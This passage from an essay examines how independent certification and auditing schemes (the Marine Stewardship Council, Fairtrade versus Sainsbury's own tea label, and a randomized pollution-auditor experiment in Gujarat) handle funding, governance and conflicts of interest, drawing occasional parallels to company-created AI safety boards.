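The blue label on certified tins of tuna and boxes of fish fingers belongs to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a London charity. Unilever, one of the world's largest seafood processors in the 1990s, wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. In 1997 it founded the MSC with the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), which had also helped to start the FSC. According to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013), environmental groups, academics, seafood trade associations and retailers then spent two years designing the criteria. The MSC has been an independent non-profit since 1999, and a fishery first used its logo in 2000.

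The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is an imperfect test of whether having a corporate founder is enough to make a label weak, because Unilever bought fish rather than catching them. A processor that expects to be selling fish in twenty years has reason to want the stocks to last, and it can change suppliers if one fleet fails an audit. However, it also wants plenty of labelled fish soon. The fleets that the MSC certifies did not found it and do not control its rules, so it counts as an independent label despite its origins.

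### Who runs it and who pays

Unilever and WWF no longer choose who runs the MSC. Its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Accounts for the Year Ended 31st March 2025* (2025) describes a board of up to nine trustees, who advertise vacancies publicly and elect new trustees for at most two three-year terms. A technical board of scientists and a council drawn from fishing companies, conservation groups, retailers and universities advise the trustees but can't overrule them, whereas the FSC's three chambers vote on its rules. Because the MSC's trustees elect their own successors, a fishing company can't gain control by recruiting allies as members, and critics can't vote the trustees out.

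The MSC's income has changed more than its governance. Brands, retailers and restaurants pay fees to use its logo, which depend on how much labelled seafood they sell. These fees provided 7% of the MSC's budget in 2006 and 49% in 2011. In the year to March 2026, they made up 93% of its £36.9 million income, while donations made up less than 2%, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Annual Report 2025-26*.

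The MSC stresses that it receives no money for assessments, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But Froese and Proelss (2012), in *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, point out that the MSC loses licence income whenever a fishery fails its assessment or has its certificate withdrawn. Big customers also have influence without a seat on the board. In 2006 Walmart pledged to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011. Christian and colleagues say this put pressure on the MSC to certify large fisheries faster. Unilever gave up control, but the MSC still depends on companies that want a large supply of certified fish.

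### How a fishery gets the label

A fishery usually starts with a confidential pre-assessment, in which a certifier estimates whether it would pass. If the fishery goes ahead, it chooses a certifier and pays for a full assessment, which typically cost between $15,000 and $120,000 in the early 2010s. The certifier's experts score the fishery on 28 indicators, grouped under three principles: the health of the fish stock, the effect on the rest of the ecosystem, and the quality of management.

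To pass, a fishery needs at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. A score between 60 and 80 brings a condition that the fishery reach 80 on that indicator within five years. Suppose a fishery scored 95, 90, 85, 70 and 65 on a principle with five equally weighted indicators. Its average would be 81, so it would pass with two conditions, and its fish could carry the label straight away.

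Independent scientists review the certifier's report, and anyone with an interest can comment on a draft. After the certifier publishes its decision, participants have 15 working days to object. A certificate lasts five years, with annual audits. A separate company, Assurance Services International (ASI), oversees the certifiers.

The label doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a perfect score. Christian and colleagues describe two Canadian swordfish fisheries that both sell their fish under it. The harpoon fishery catches only swordfish and got full marks on ecosystem effects. The longline fishery caught about 20,000 swordfish a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks and more than 1,300 sea turtles. It barely passed on ecosystem effects, with six conditions attached.

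As in forestry, certifiers have reason to be lenient, because their clients pay them and granting a certificate can bring years of audit work. After reading more than 100 assessments and related documents, Froese and Proelss "could not help the feeling" that certifiers were bending rules for their clients. This was only an impression, but experiments with pollution auditors have since measured the same conflict of interest directly.

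### Are the certified stocks healthy?

Most of the research on the label's results concerns fish stocks, which scientists can measure more easily than damage to the seabed. They compare a stock's total weight, or biomass, with BMSY, the biomass that supports the largest catch fishers can take indefinitely. (BMSY is typically 20% to 50% of what the stock would weigh if nobody fished it.) They also check for overfishing, which means fishing faster than FMSY, the rate that keeps the stock around BMSY.

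Froese and Proelss collected the latest estimates for the stocks that the MSC had certified by April 2011. They found too little information to judge 11% of them. Of the rest, 31% were below BMSY and subject to overfishing, even with a 10% margin on each measure. In a fifth of the cases with an official management plan, the plan aimed for a fishing rate more than 10% above FMSY.

MSC staff and advisers rejected this. Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2013), in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss*, examined 45 certified stocks and reported that none was overfished. But the two sides defined "overfished" differently. Froese and Proelss called a stock overfished if fishing had pushed it below BMSY, the level to which countries are expected to rebuild stocks under treaties on the law of the sea. Agnew and colleagues called it overfished only if it had fallen below a "limit reference point", by default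 half of BMSY, below which a stock risks producing too few young fish. The MSC calls stocks between the two levels "depleted".

North Sea saithe, a relative of cod, shows how much the definition of "overfished" matters. One estimate put the stock at 37% of BMSY, with fishing 27% above the sustainable rate. That made the stock badly overfished by one definition, but not by that of its managers, who had set the limit at only about 20% of BMSY.

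Both definitions have problems. A perfectly managed stock will fluctuate around BMSY and spend about half its time below it, so "overfished" is a harsh word for any dip. Froese and Proelss's main figure largely avoids this objection because it counts only stocks that were also being fished too heavily. Under the official definition, a stock that few shoppers would consider sustainable can avoid being classed as overfished because the limit is low.

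The two teams disagreed about more than definitions. In a reply, *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?*, Froese and Proelss noted that the analysis by their critics, Agnew and colleagues, put 12 of the 45 stocks (27%) below BMSY and 7 (16%) above FMSY. So at most 16% had both problems, about half the share that Froese and Proelss had found. The teams studied different sets of stocks, and Agnew and colleagues considered some of Froese and Proelss's estimates of BMSY unrealistic. Even by Agnew and colleagues' figures, the MSC's label was on fish from stocks subject to overfishing, which its rules allowed in some circumstances.

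A shopper may care more about how certified fish compares with uncertified fish. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. The uncertified group included 25 stocks whose fisheries had been advised, after pre-assessment, not to continue with certification.

| | Certified (45) | All uncertified (179) | Advised not to continue (25) |
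|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass above BMSY | 74% | 44% | 16% |
| Fishing rate below the sustainable maximum | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| Below BMSY and subject to overfishing | 9% | 28% | 44% |

Six of the 22 authors worked for the MSC, and three more sat unpaid on its technical board. The six jobs had been declared, but the journal dropped the statement by mistake and restored it only in 2019, in a *Correction*. These ties are less worrying because the critics Froese and Proelss also found that healthy, moderately fished stocks were three to four times as common in certified seafood as in the world's stocks overall, and still advised people to buy certified seafood.

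The label therefore helps shoppers find healthier stocks, but it may not have made them healthier. The stocks that were later certified began to diverge from uncertified ones in the 1980s, and the MSC certified nothing before 1999. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the certified stocks, mostly in rich countries with strong fisheries agencies, were already doing well, which is a clear example of the selection effect.

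There is little evidence on how stocks fare after certification. Froese and Proelss found 12 stocks that were below BMSY when the MSC certified them. Six of these grew, two hardly changed and four shrank by more than 10%. Gutiérrez and colleagues found growth in seven of the ten stocks for which they had more than five years of data. Neither comparison included similar uncertified stocks, so neither can show what effect the label had.

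### One successful objection in nineteen

Outsiders can try to stop a certificate through the objection procedure, but they rarely formally succeed. Christian and colleagues found 19 formal objections between 2001 and 2011, one of which prevented certification. That objection came from Marine Scotland, part of the Scottish government, which challenged a Faroese mackerel fishery after the Faroe Islands had left international talks and set their own catch limit. Conservation groups filed most of the 18 unsuccessful objections. Several of the researchers worked for groups that had objected, including Greenpeace and Oceana, but their count is easy to check because they list every case.

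Three of the 19 objections never reached a ruling on the merits. One objector withdrew because of the cost, another did not pay the fee, and the third reached an agreement with the fishery. Excluding those three, one objection in 16 succeeded, which is still a very low rate.

A low success rate could mean that the assessments were sound or that the procedure rejected good objections. If the procedure never overturns a correct certificate, the success rate is the share of challenged certificates that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that it overturns. If 6% are wrong and the procedure catches 90% of them, 5.4% of objections succeed, or about one in 19. The result is the same if 60% are wrong and it catches 9%. A low rate can therefore rule out many bad certificates combined with an effective appeal, but it can't show whether the certifier is careful or the appeal is useless.

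The rules suggest that *c* was low. Objectors had to show an adjudicator, usually a lawyer whom the MSC had chosen from its own list, that there had been a serious procedural irregularity, a material mistake or omission, or a score that "no reasonable certification body" could have given. The adjudicator did not decide whether the fishery was sustainable, so many wrong but defensible scores would survive. Even after a successful objection, the certifier made the final decision. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010), a critique that the Pew Charitable Trusts carried, says that objecting could cost up to £15,000 until the MSC cut the maximum to £5,000 that August. High fees should have discouraged weak objections, so the ones that went ahead should have succeeded more often than average.

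The dispute over Pacific hake, caught off the United States and Canada, shows how narrow the review could be. Objectors complained that the certifier had left out the latest stock assessment, which showed a higher risk of overfishing. The adjudicator ruled that the certifier was entitled to leave it out because it had appeared partway through the process. The hake did not collapse. Gutiérrez and colleagues put the stock well above BMSY in 2010, although Christian and colleagues cite estimates that it was still below its managers' target. The certificate may have been defensible, but the ruling was little evidence of whether it was.

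*w* is harder to estimate. The good average health of certified stocks suggests that it was not very large, as does the fact that certifiers had advised 55% of 447 applicants not to continue after pre-assessment. But many objections concerned seabirds, turtles or the seabed, which stock health does not measure. WWF's New Zealand branch was among those who objected to certifying the country's hoki fishery in 2006, partly because of its trawling and seabird deaths. The hoki stocks have since grown strongly, and the fishery marked 25 years of certification in 2026, but neither fact shows whether the certifiers were right about the seabirds.

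The MSC counts success differently. Its undated page, *The MSC objections procedure*, reports objections in 46 completed assessments since 2001. Two fisheries failed to win certification as a result, but four out of five objections led to some change in the assessment. After environmental groups objected, for example, the North Sea brown shrimp fishery agreed to do more to protect habitats and reduce its catch of other species. The MSC did this analysis itself, and "some change" can mean anything from a new duty to a minor correction.

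By these numbers, outsiders could often use the objections procedure to improve a certificate's terms, but they almost never stopped a certificate. For any body that hears appeals, it is more useful to know what test it applies and what changed in each case than how many appeals it upheld. Those details may be hard to get. According to Ramsingh (2013), the MSC said in 2013 that its procedure did not require it to disclose the details of objections that an adjudicator had dismissed.

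The objections procedure changed in February 2025, initially as a twelve-month pilot. ASI now investigates most objections itself, and only exceptional cases go to an adjudication hearing. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Changes to the MSC Objections Process* says the new procedure should take two or three months instead of up to nine and remove the perceived need for lawyers. ASI publishes its findings, and the certifier must respond to them before it can grant the certificate.

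This should help small groups that could not afford a hearing. But ASI already supervises the certifiers, so a serious error by one of them may also reflect badly on ASI's oversight. ASI reviewed 50 old objections and agreed with the adjudicators on more than 95% of them, which shows that it would apply the old test in much the same way, but not that the test was good.

### Alaska sets up its own programme

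Fisheries that dislike the MSC can also leave it. In 2012 most of Alaska's large salmon processors withdrew their support for MSC certification and turned to Responsible Fisheries Management (RFM), a programme created by the Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute, which is a partnership between the state and its seafood industry. Under RFM, outside certifiers check fisheries against criteria based on United Nations guidelines, and companies pay no fee for the logo. A separate non-profit took over the programme in 2020.

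Judging by the salmon fishery's later record, the processors probably didn't leave the MSC programme to avoid imminent failure. An association of fishing-vessel owners took over as the MSC's client, and in 2013 a certifier found that 13 of the fishery's 14 parts met the standard, as Towers reported for The Fish Site. The fishery began its fifth MSC assessment in 2022, and an adjudicator allowed it to proceed after two objections, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Alaska Salmon Fishery Recommended for Recertification Following Objections*. Since the same fishery, under the same state managers, could satisfy both programmes, the health of its salmon isn't evidence of which programme is stricter.

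The processors probably left for more commercial reasons. RFM was cheaper to use, and it promoted Alaska's name instead of a London charity's. But their departure put pressure on the MSC, whose income depends on the volume of labelled fish. If the MSC tightens its rules, it has to consider which large suppliers might leave, including those that could meet the new rules.

Companies gain less from choosing their own certifier when buyers won't accept its label. Walmart agreed to accept Alaska's programme as an alternative to the MSC, but European buyers kept asking for the MSC's label, and many of the processors had returned to the MSC by 2015.

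### Suspensions and a standard under revision

Some MSC decisions have gone against the fisheries paying for certification. The annual audit of Iberian sardine found the stock below its limit, and the fishery's certificate was suspended in January 2012. The certificate for north-east Atlantic mackerel, a stock with landings of more than 700,000 tonnes a year, was also under suspension that year. In both cases the fisheries lost a market and the MSC lost licence income.

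At the end of March 2026 the MSC had 624 certified fisheries and 39 suspended ones. The suspended fisheries were about 6% of the total but accounted for only 0.1% of the world's wild catch, compared with 18.4% for the certified ones, so most of the suspended fisheries must be small. A count of suspensions therefore overstates how much fish they affect. This doesn't by itself show favouritism towards big fisheries, because small ones may have weaker data and management.

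The MSC also claims credit for 675 improvements by fisheries over three years. In one of its recent examples, a trawl fishery in British Columbia worked with environmental groups to cut its accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90%, and won certification in December 2025. Much of the label's effect may come before certification. Christian and colleagues cite a 2011 study, which the MSC commissioned from one of its own certifiers, that found the potential for change was greatest while fisheries were trying to reach the minimum standard. On one measure of stock status, 9% of fisheries later rose to a score of 80 or more and 9% fell below 80.

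That makes the level of the minimum especially important, and the MSC is still adjusting it. It published version 3.0 of its fisheries standard in 2022 and was revising it again in 2026. Giles Bolton, who chairs the trustees, expects the result to reflect "robust science and the practical realities on the water". Outsiders will be able to compare the final text with the 2022 version to see which requirements the MSC has relaxed.

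## Fair trade: the Fairtrade mark and companies' own schemes

Fairtrade exists to help farmers and workers, who can speak for themselves, unlike forests and fish, which need campaigners and scientists to speak for them. It therefore also raises the question of whether the people a scheme protects have any say in running it. Fair trade also provides a close parallel to a company's own safety board. In 2017 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's replaced the Fairtrade mark on its main teas with its own standard, with an advisory board that it had set up.

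### A minimum price and a premium

Fairtrade began in the Netherlands in 1988, when a church-based charity responded to low coffee prices by creating a label for coffee that paid growers better. Similar labels in other countries joined it in 1997 under an umbrella association, now called Fairtrade International. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, describe the two main ways the system tries to raise incomes. Anyone who buys coffee as Fairtrade must pay at least a fixed minimum price, however low the market falls, and must add a premium:

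price paid = the higher of (minimum price, market price) + premium.

From 2011 the Fairtrade minimum price for ordinary washed arabica was $1.40 a pound and the premium was $0.20. A buyer paid $1.60 when the market price was $1.00, and $2.00 when it was $1.80.

The farmers' organisation, typically a cooperative, has to spend the premium on shared projects such as a school, a clinic or better processing equipment, and its members choose the projects democratically. Since 2011 Fairtrade International has required coffee growers to put five cents of the premium into quality or productivity.

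### Half the votes

Under Fairtrade International's *Constitution of the Association* (2026), the members are national organisations, which promote and license the mark, mainly where shoppers buy the goods, and three producer networks, which represent farmers and workers in Africa, in Asia and the Pacific, and in Latin America and the Caribbean. Each group has half the votes in the General Assembly, however many members it has, while retailers and brands have none. Ordinary decisions need a majority, so either group can block any proposal if its delegates all vote together.

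This arrangement is unusual and fairly new. A 2023 review of six standards bodies by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, found that producers with seats often had votes but rarely a veto. According to Fairtrade International, producers had three of the 22 votes at the annual meeting before a reform in 2013.

The votes affect the standards only indirectly. The General Assembly elects a governing board, with equal numbers from each group and at least three independent members. That board appoints the executives, who approve the standards. Fairtrade's price rules protect producers, but producers must also follow its rules on farming and labour, and with half the votes they could in principle try to weaken those rules.

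This makes separate checking more important. In 2003 Fairtrade International set up a certifier, FLOCERT, as a subsidiary meant to act independently of the people who write the standards. FLOCERT's *Impartiality Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) acknowledges the potential conflict of interest and lists precautions against it. FLOCERT chooses and pays the auditors, so a farm can't pick a lenient one. No auditor may inspect the same customer more than three times in a row, and anyone who has advised an organisation on a standard must wait three years before auditing it against that standard. Once a year, staff sample cases for warning signs, such as a sudden drop in the number of problems found or repeated exceptions for the same customer. Germany's national accreditation body checks the auditors' work. These are FLOCERT's own rules, and they don't show how well it follows them. FLOCERT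 still gets its income from the businesses it certifies, although no single auditor depends on any one of them.

### Sainsbury's makes its own label

Sainsbury's was the world's biggest seller of Fairtrade goods when it announced its "Fairly Traded" tea in May 2017. It presented the scheme as a pilot that would give African tea farmers a guaranteed minimum price, a "social premium" and advice on problems such as climate change. It also invited the Fairtrade Foundation, Fairtrade's British member, to be a partner.

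The foundation refused, and according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Farmers are clear*, the decision came from Fairtrade-certified farmers whom Fairtrade International had consulted. The switch affected about 229,000 Fairtrade-certified farmers. In an open letter that The Grocer quoted, African tea producers told Sainsbury's that its model would "bring about disempowerment" and objected to "the power and control that Sainsbury's seeks to exert over us".

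They objected mainly to who would control the premium. Under Fairtrade, a farmers' organisation received the money and its members decided how to spend it. The Fairtrade Foundation said that under the new scheme, farmers would have to apply to a board for money they had already earned, with no guarantee of getting it.

Sainsbury's gave its fullest answer to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising. It said that producers would receive an equivalent premium and still develop their own spending plans. They would share these with the advisory board, which could suggest improvements or extra support. Sainsbury's would set aside money for each producer organisation based on how much tea the organisation had sold, and would keep the money available for two years if Sainsbury's stopped buying. The advisory board would have an independent chair and up to nine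 members, only three of them Sainsbury's employees. The accounting firm PwC would check the premium funds, and the results would be public. Sainsbury's also pointed out that Fairtrade itself was setting up special schemes with companies, some of which didn't follow Fairtrade's usual rules on prices and premiums.

The planned safeguards were respectable, with outsiders holding most of the seats and a promised outside audit. But Sainsbury's said the outsiders would come from charities, universities and campaign groups, and didn't mention any seats for farmers. Its own senior managers had set up the board and would run it. Even if Sainsbury's kept every promise about the money, the producers' complaint would still hold, because sharing a plan with a buyer's advisory board gives them less power than having the right to decide.

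Sainsbury's also had plenty of bargaining power. The Independent reported that Malawi, one of the three countries in the pilot, sold around 90% of its tea to Britain. A producer there who disliked the board's advice might have hesitated to tell a major customer.

Some of the critics also had interests at stake. The Fairtrade Foundation stood to lose licence fees, and Oxfam, CAFOD, Christian Aid and Traidcraft, which all criticised the scheme, had helped to found the Foundation. But such interests don't explain the farmers' letter, because Sainsbury's was offering the farmers about the same premium.

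In March 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled on two complaints from the MP Stella Creasy about Sainsbury's "Fairly Traded" tea. It upheld the first, finding that a page on the company's website was misleading because shoppers could think the tea belonged to the official Fairtrade scheme. It rejected the second, that the label misled people about the tea's ethical standards. The ASA reasoned that shoppers would expect measures on fair prices and working conditions, and that Sainsbury's had shown it had a system for both. It noted that the scheme might be less independent than Fairtrade, but thought shoppers were unlikely to know how such schemes worked in detail. An advertising regulator compares a label with what the public expects of it, so a company can satisfy the regulator without giving farmers any control.

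### How the scheme ended

Campaigners against the scheme gathered more than 100,000 signatures and protested outside Sainsbury's annual meeting in July 2017. Charities had feared that the company would extend the label to bananas, coffee and sugar. It never did, and The Grocer attributes this to the campaign.

In early 2021 Sainsbury's decided to move the tea to a third label, the Rainforest Alliance, which already certified most of the producers. A spokeswoman called this the "natural next step for the pilot" and said the company had learned a lot, but didn't give the results. In 2017 the Fairtrade Foundation's chief executive, Michael Gidney, had asked for a thorough evaluation before any expansion (Sustainable Brands, *Sainsbury’s Ruffles Certifiers' Feathers with Launch of In-House ‘Fairly Traded’ Label*). Alistair Smith of the campaign group Banana Link called the new label a downgrade,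 because the Rainforest Alliance guaranteed neither a minimum price nor a fixed premium.

In May 2025, Sainsbury's announced in *Purpose in action* that it would convert all its own-brand black tea to Fairtrade that summer. It expected the premium to farmers and workers to rise to more than £1 million a year. Unlike the trade association behind SFI, which gradually reformed its label, Sainsbury's abandoned its own label within about four years and eventually returned to the Fairtrade mark.

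It's hard to say why. The campaign clearly hurt, but a retailer may also find it expensive to run its own standard, audits and advisory board for a few kinds of tea. There is no public sign that the advisory board pushed for either change.

### A company scheme that lasted

Starbucks has kept its own scheme for much longer. It launched C.A.F.E. Practices (Coffee and Farmer Equity) in 2004, with rules it had developed with the environmental group Conservation International. Outside firms inspect the farms, and another company, SCS Global Services, approves and supervises the inspectors. Starbucks publishes the inspectors' scorecard and in 2015 reported that 99% of its coffee met the standard. That figure doesn't measure whether the scheme made farmers better off.

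The inspections are therefore independent of the company, as they are under Fairtrade, but Starbucks owns the standard and can change it without a vote by farmers. The scheme also guarantees no minimum price.

At least one study has compared how farmers do under a company scheme and under Fairtrade. In 2011 Ruerd Ruben and Guillermo Zuniga compared coffee farmers in northern Nicaragua who sold under Fairtrade, the Rainforest Alliance or Starbucks's own scheme, C.A.F.E. Practices, with similar farmers who had no certificate. Fairtrade farmers got better prices than the uncertified ones, but the other two schemes did better on yields and quality. This favours the company scheme, though the selection effect may explain part of it, since Starbucks buys only coffee that meets its quality requirements. One survey in one region isn't enough to show which kind of scheme does more for farmers.

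### Who gained in Costa Rica

There is better evidence on the effect of Fairtrade itself. Dragusanu and colleagues followed 329 Costa Rican coffee mills, which process the farmers' harvest, from 1999 to 2014. Managers of cooperatives there told the researchers that producers often turned to Fairtrade when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. This selection effect may be the opposite of the one in fishing, where fisheries with healthy stocks tended to join. A simple comparison of coffee producers with and without Fairtrade could therefore make the label look less effective than it is.

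Dragusanu and colleagues dealt with this by using the minimum price. The guarantee is worth much more when the world price is below the minimum, as it was in nine of the years they studied. They controlled for permanent differences between mills and for shocks that hit all mills in a given year, then tested whether certified mills did better in low-price years. In the low-price years, certification was associated with about 7.5 cents a pound more for exported coffee, when the average export price was $1.47. Certified mills also earned more revenue and were less likely to close.

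But each extra cent of difference between the Fairtrade price and the market price brought a certified mill only about 0.11 cents on its exports. The likely reason is that mills could sell only around 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade and had to sell the rest at ordinary prices. (The estimate is imprecise, and errors in the data may have made it too low.)

The researchers then used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who received the money. The last column below compares a district with an average amount of Fairtrade certification to one with none.

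| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Estimated effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | +2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No detectable effect |
| Intermediaries, such as transporters and traders | 6% | −2.6% |

Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, so the label narrowed that gap, as its founders might have hoped. But the researchers found no detectable gain for the largest and poorest group. They also found no benefit for neighbours outside the coffee trade or for school enrolment, although cooperatives commonly spent the premium on schools and scholarships. These are short-run effects and exclude any slower benefit from credit or lasting relationships with buyers.

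### How new entrants used up the gain

de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, explain why so little certified coffee sells as Fairtrade. Any cooperative that meets the standard and pays for certification can join, but shoppers buy only so much Fairtrade coffee. If a cooperative sells a share *s* of its certified coffee as Fairtrade, its net gain per certified pound is

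*s* × (premium + any gap between the minimum price and a lower market price) − *c*,

where *c* is the cost of certification per pound. As long as the expected gain is positive, more cooperatives have reason to join, which lowers *s* for everyone. Suppose the premium is 10 cents, the market price is above the minimum and certification costs 3 cents. The gain disappears once *s* falls to 30%. If a slump in coffee prices raises the total benefit to 60 cents, *s* can fall to 5% before the gain disappears, so the guarantee attracts the most competition when farmers need it most.

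They tested this with the records of a large association of Guatemalan cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. The association sometimes split one delivery between Fairtrade and ordinary buyers, which let them compare prices for the same beans. Buyers followed the rules closely. In 2001–03 the Fairtrade price was about 60 cents a pound above a market price of 61 cents. But the association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as Fairtrade, and at the worst of the slump it sold only 13%. Averaged over all its certified coffee, the extra 60 cents came to about 10 cents a pound.

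Over the whole period, the average gain after certification costs was 2.5 cents a pound, or roughly $20 to $50 a year for a typical grower. From 2005 to 2009 the association lost 1.2 cents a pound. Fairtrade also did little to steady prices. The standard deviation of the association's average price was 32.0 cents, compared with an estimated 32.4 without Fairtrade and 14.3 if it could have sold everything on Fairtrade terms.

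This evidence comes from one association, and the certification cost is an estimate. Still, it is a good example of a scheme whose members follow the rules without achieving much of what the rules were for. An audit of every Fairtrade sale would have found little wrong. de Janvry and colleagues add that local certifiers were paid for each certification, which gave them a reason to certify more coffee than the market could take.

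### Being paid and having a vote

A scheme can pay the people it is supposed to help without giving them any control over it. Fairtrade tries to give farmers both payments and control, whereas Sainsbury's offered similar payments but kept control of its scheme. Farmers may hardly notice the difference while they and the company agree. But if the company wants to change the terms, farmers may be able to stop it if they have votes; otherwise, they have to hope it takes their objections into account.

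The coffee studies measure the payments but provide very little evidence about the effect of the votes, because nearly all their data come from before producers gained half the votes in 2013. Equal voting may not have changed much for individual farmers, either. *Fairtrade governance and producer voices* notes that researchers know relatively little about what the reforms have meant for them.

The dispute over tea does give one example of producers' influence. After hearing from certified farmers, Fairtrade turned down its largest retail partner, at some cost to its own licence income. A body that existed only to reassure shoppers would have had good reason to accept. But the farmers could only withhold Fairtrade's support. Sainsbury's changed labels three times between 2017 and 2025, and the farmers had no vote on any change.

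Who counts as a producer also matters. In a Costa Rican cooperative, the farmers are members and vote on the premium, but the pickers they hire at harvest generally are not members. Pickers might have gained nothing even with a vote, since the higher price goes to whoever sells the coffee, but they had no formal way to ask for a share. A panel of outside experts, such as OpenAI's council on well-being, can leave a similar gap if the people affected by the company's products have no part in choosing the panel's members, even when those members are independent of the company.

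## Pollution audits, chemicals and nuclear power: single features put to the test

Labels differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute their results to any one feature. The FSC and CERTFOR, for example, had different founders, drafters and members. Three cases from heavy industry come closer to testing single features, though none isolates one perfectly. Researchers in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors but left the pollution limits alone. The American chemical industry ran a safety programme for about fifteen years without mandatory outside checks, then added them. American nuclear operators founded their own inspectorate, which is probably the best evidence in favour of safety bodies created by industry.

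### An experiment with auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year and report it to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Farmers had sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the experiment described here. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as fisheries do when they apply for the MSC's label.

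The court had added strict-looking safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

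Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly moved about half the plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
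3. Engineers from independent colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that such back-checks could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

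Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors also reported an implausible number of readings just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

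| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many narrow passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned to at random. So the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms, and whether an auditor was trustworthy depended on the terms of the job.

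Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

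The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, but many of them remained over the limit. This makes sense because an accurate report mattered to a plant when it could lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they were over ten times the limit.

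### Which part of the package worked

The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, so it shows that the package as a whole produced the more honest reports. But it can't separate the effects of random auditor assignment, flat pay and back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test the parts separately.

There is some weaker evidence about individual features. Auditors' pay was tied to accuracy only from the second year, and their readings at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as that change began, with no similar jump elsewhere. But something else could have changed at those plants that year. Another result hints that back-checks mattered by themselves. After the engineers started checking plants under the old system, auditors whose work they had recently checked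 reported more accurately at those plants.

The parts probably work better together. If plants can still choose their auditors, back-checks do little to stop auditors from building a reputation for leniency. If nobody checks the readings, a well-paid auditor can keep the extra money and still invent them. A safety board or outside evaluator with a guaranteed fee is therefore not necessarily more candid if the company can replace it and nobody ever repeats its work.

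In 2015, after waiting three years for court approval, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. But 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator was still reviewing the audit reports itself instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said that it had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that staffing, money and the influence of existing auditors kept it from adopting the rest. The 80% figure comes from the full package, and the partial version may well have achieved less.

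The same thing may be happening nationally. India's new environmental audit rules, issued in August 2025, assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need repeat audits where the risk is highest and pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

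### The chemical industry's velvet glove

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and by 1990 only 14% viewed it favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at one company also hurt more careful ones. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

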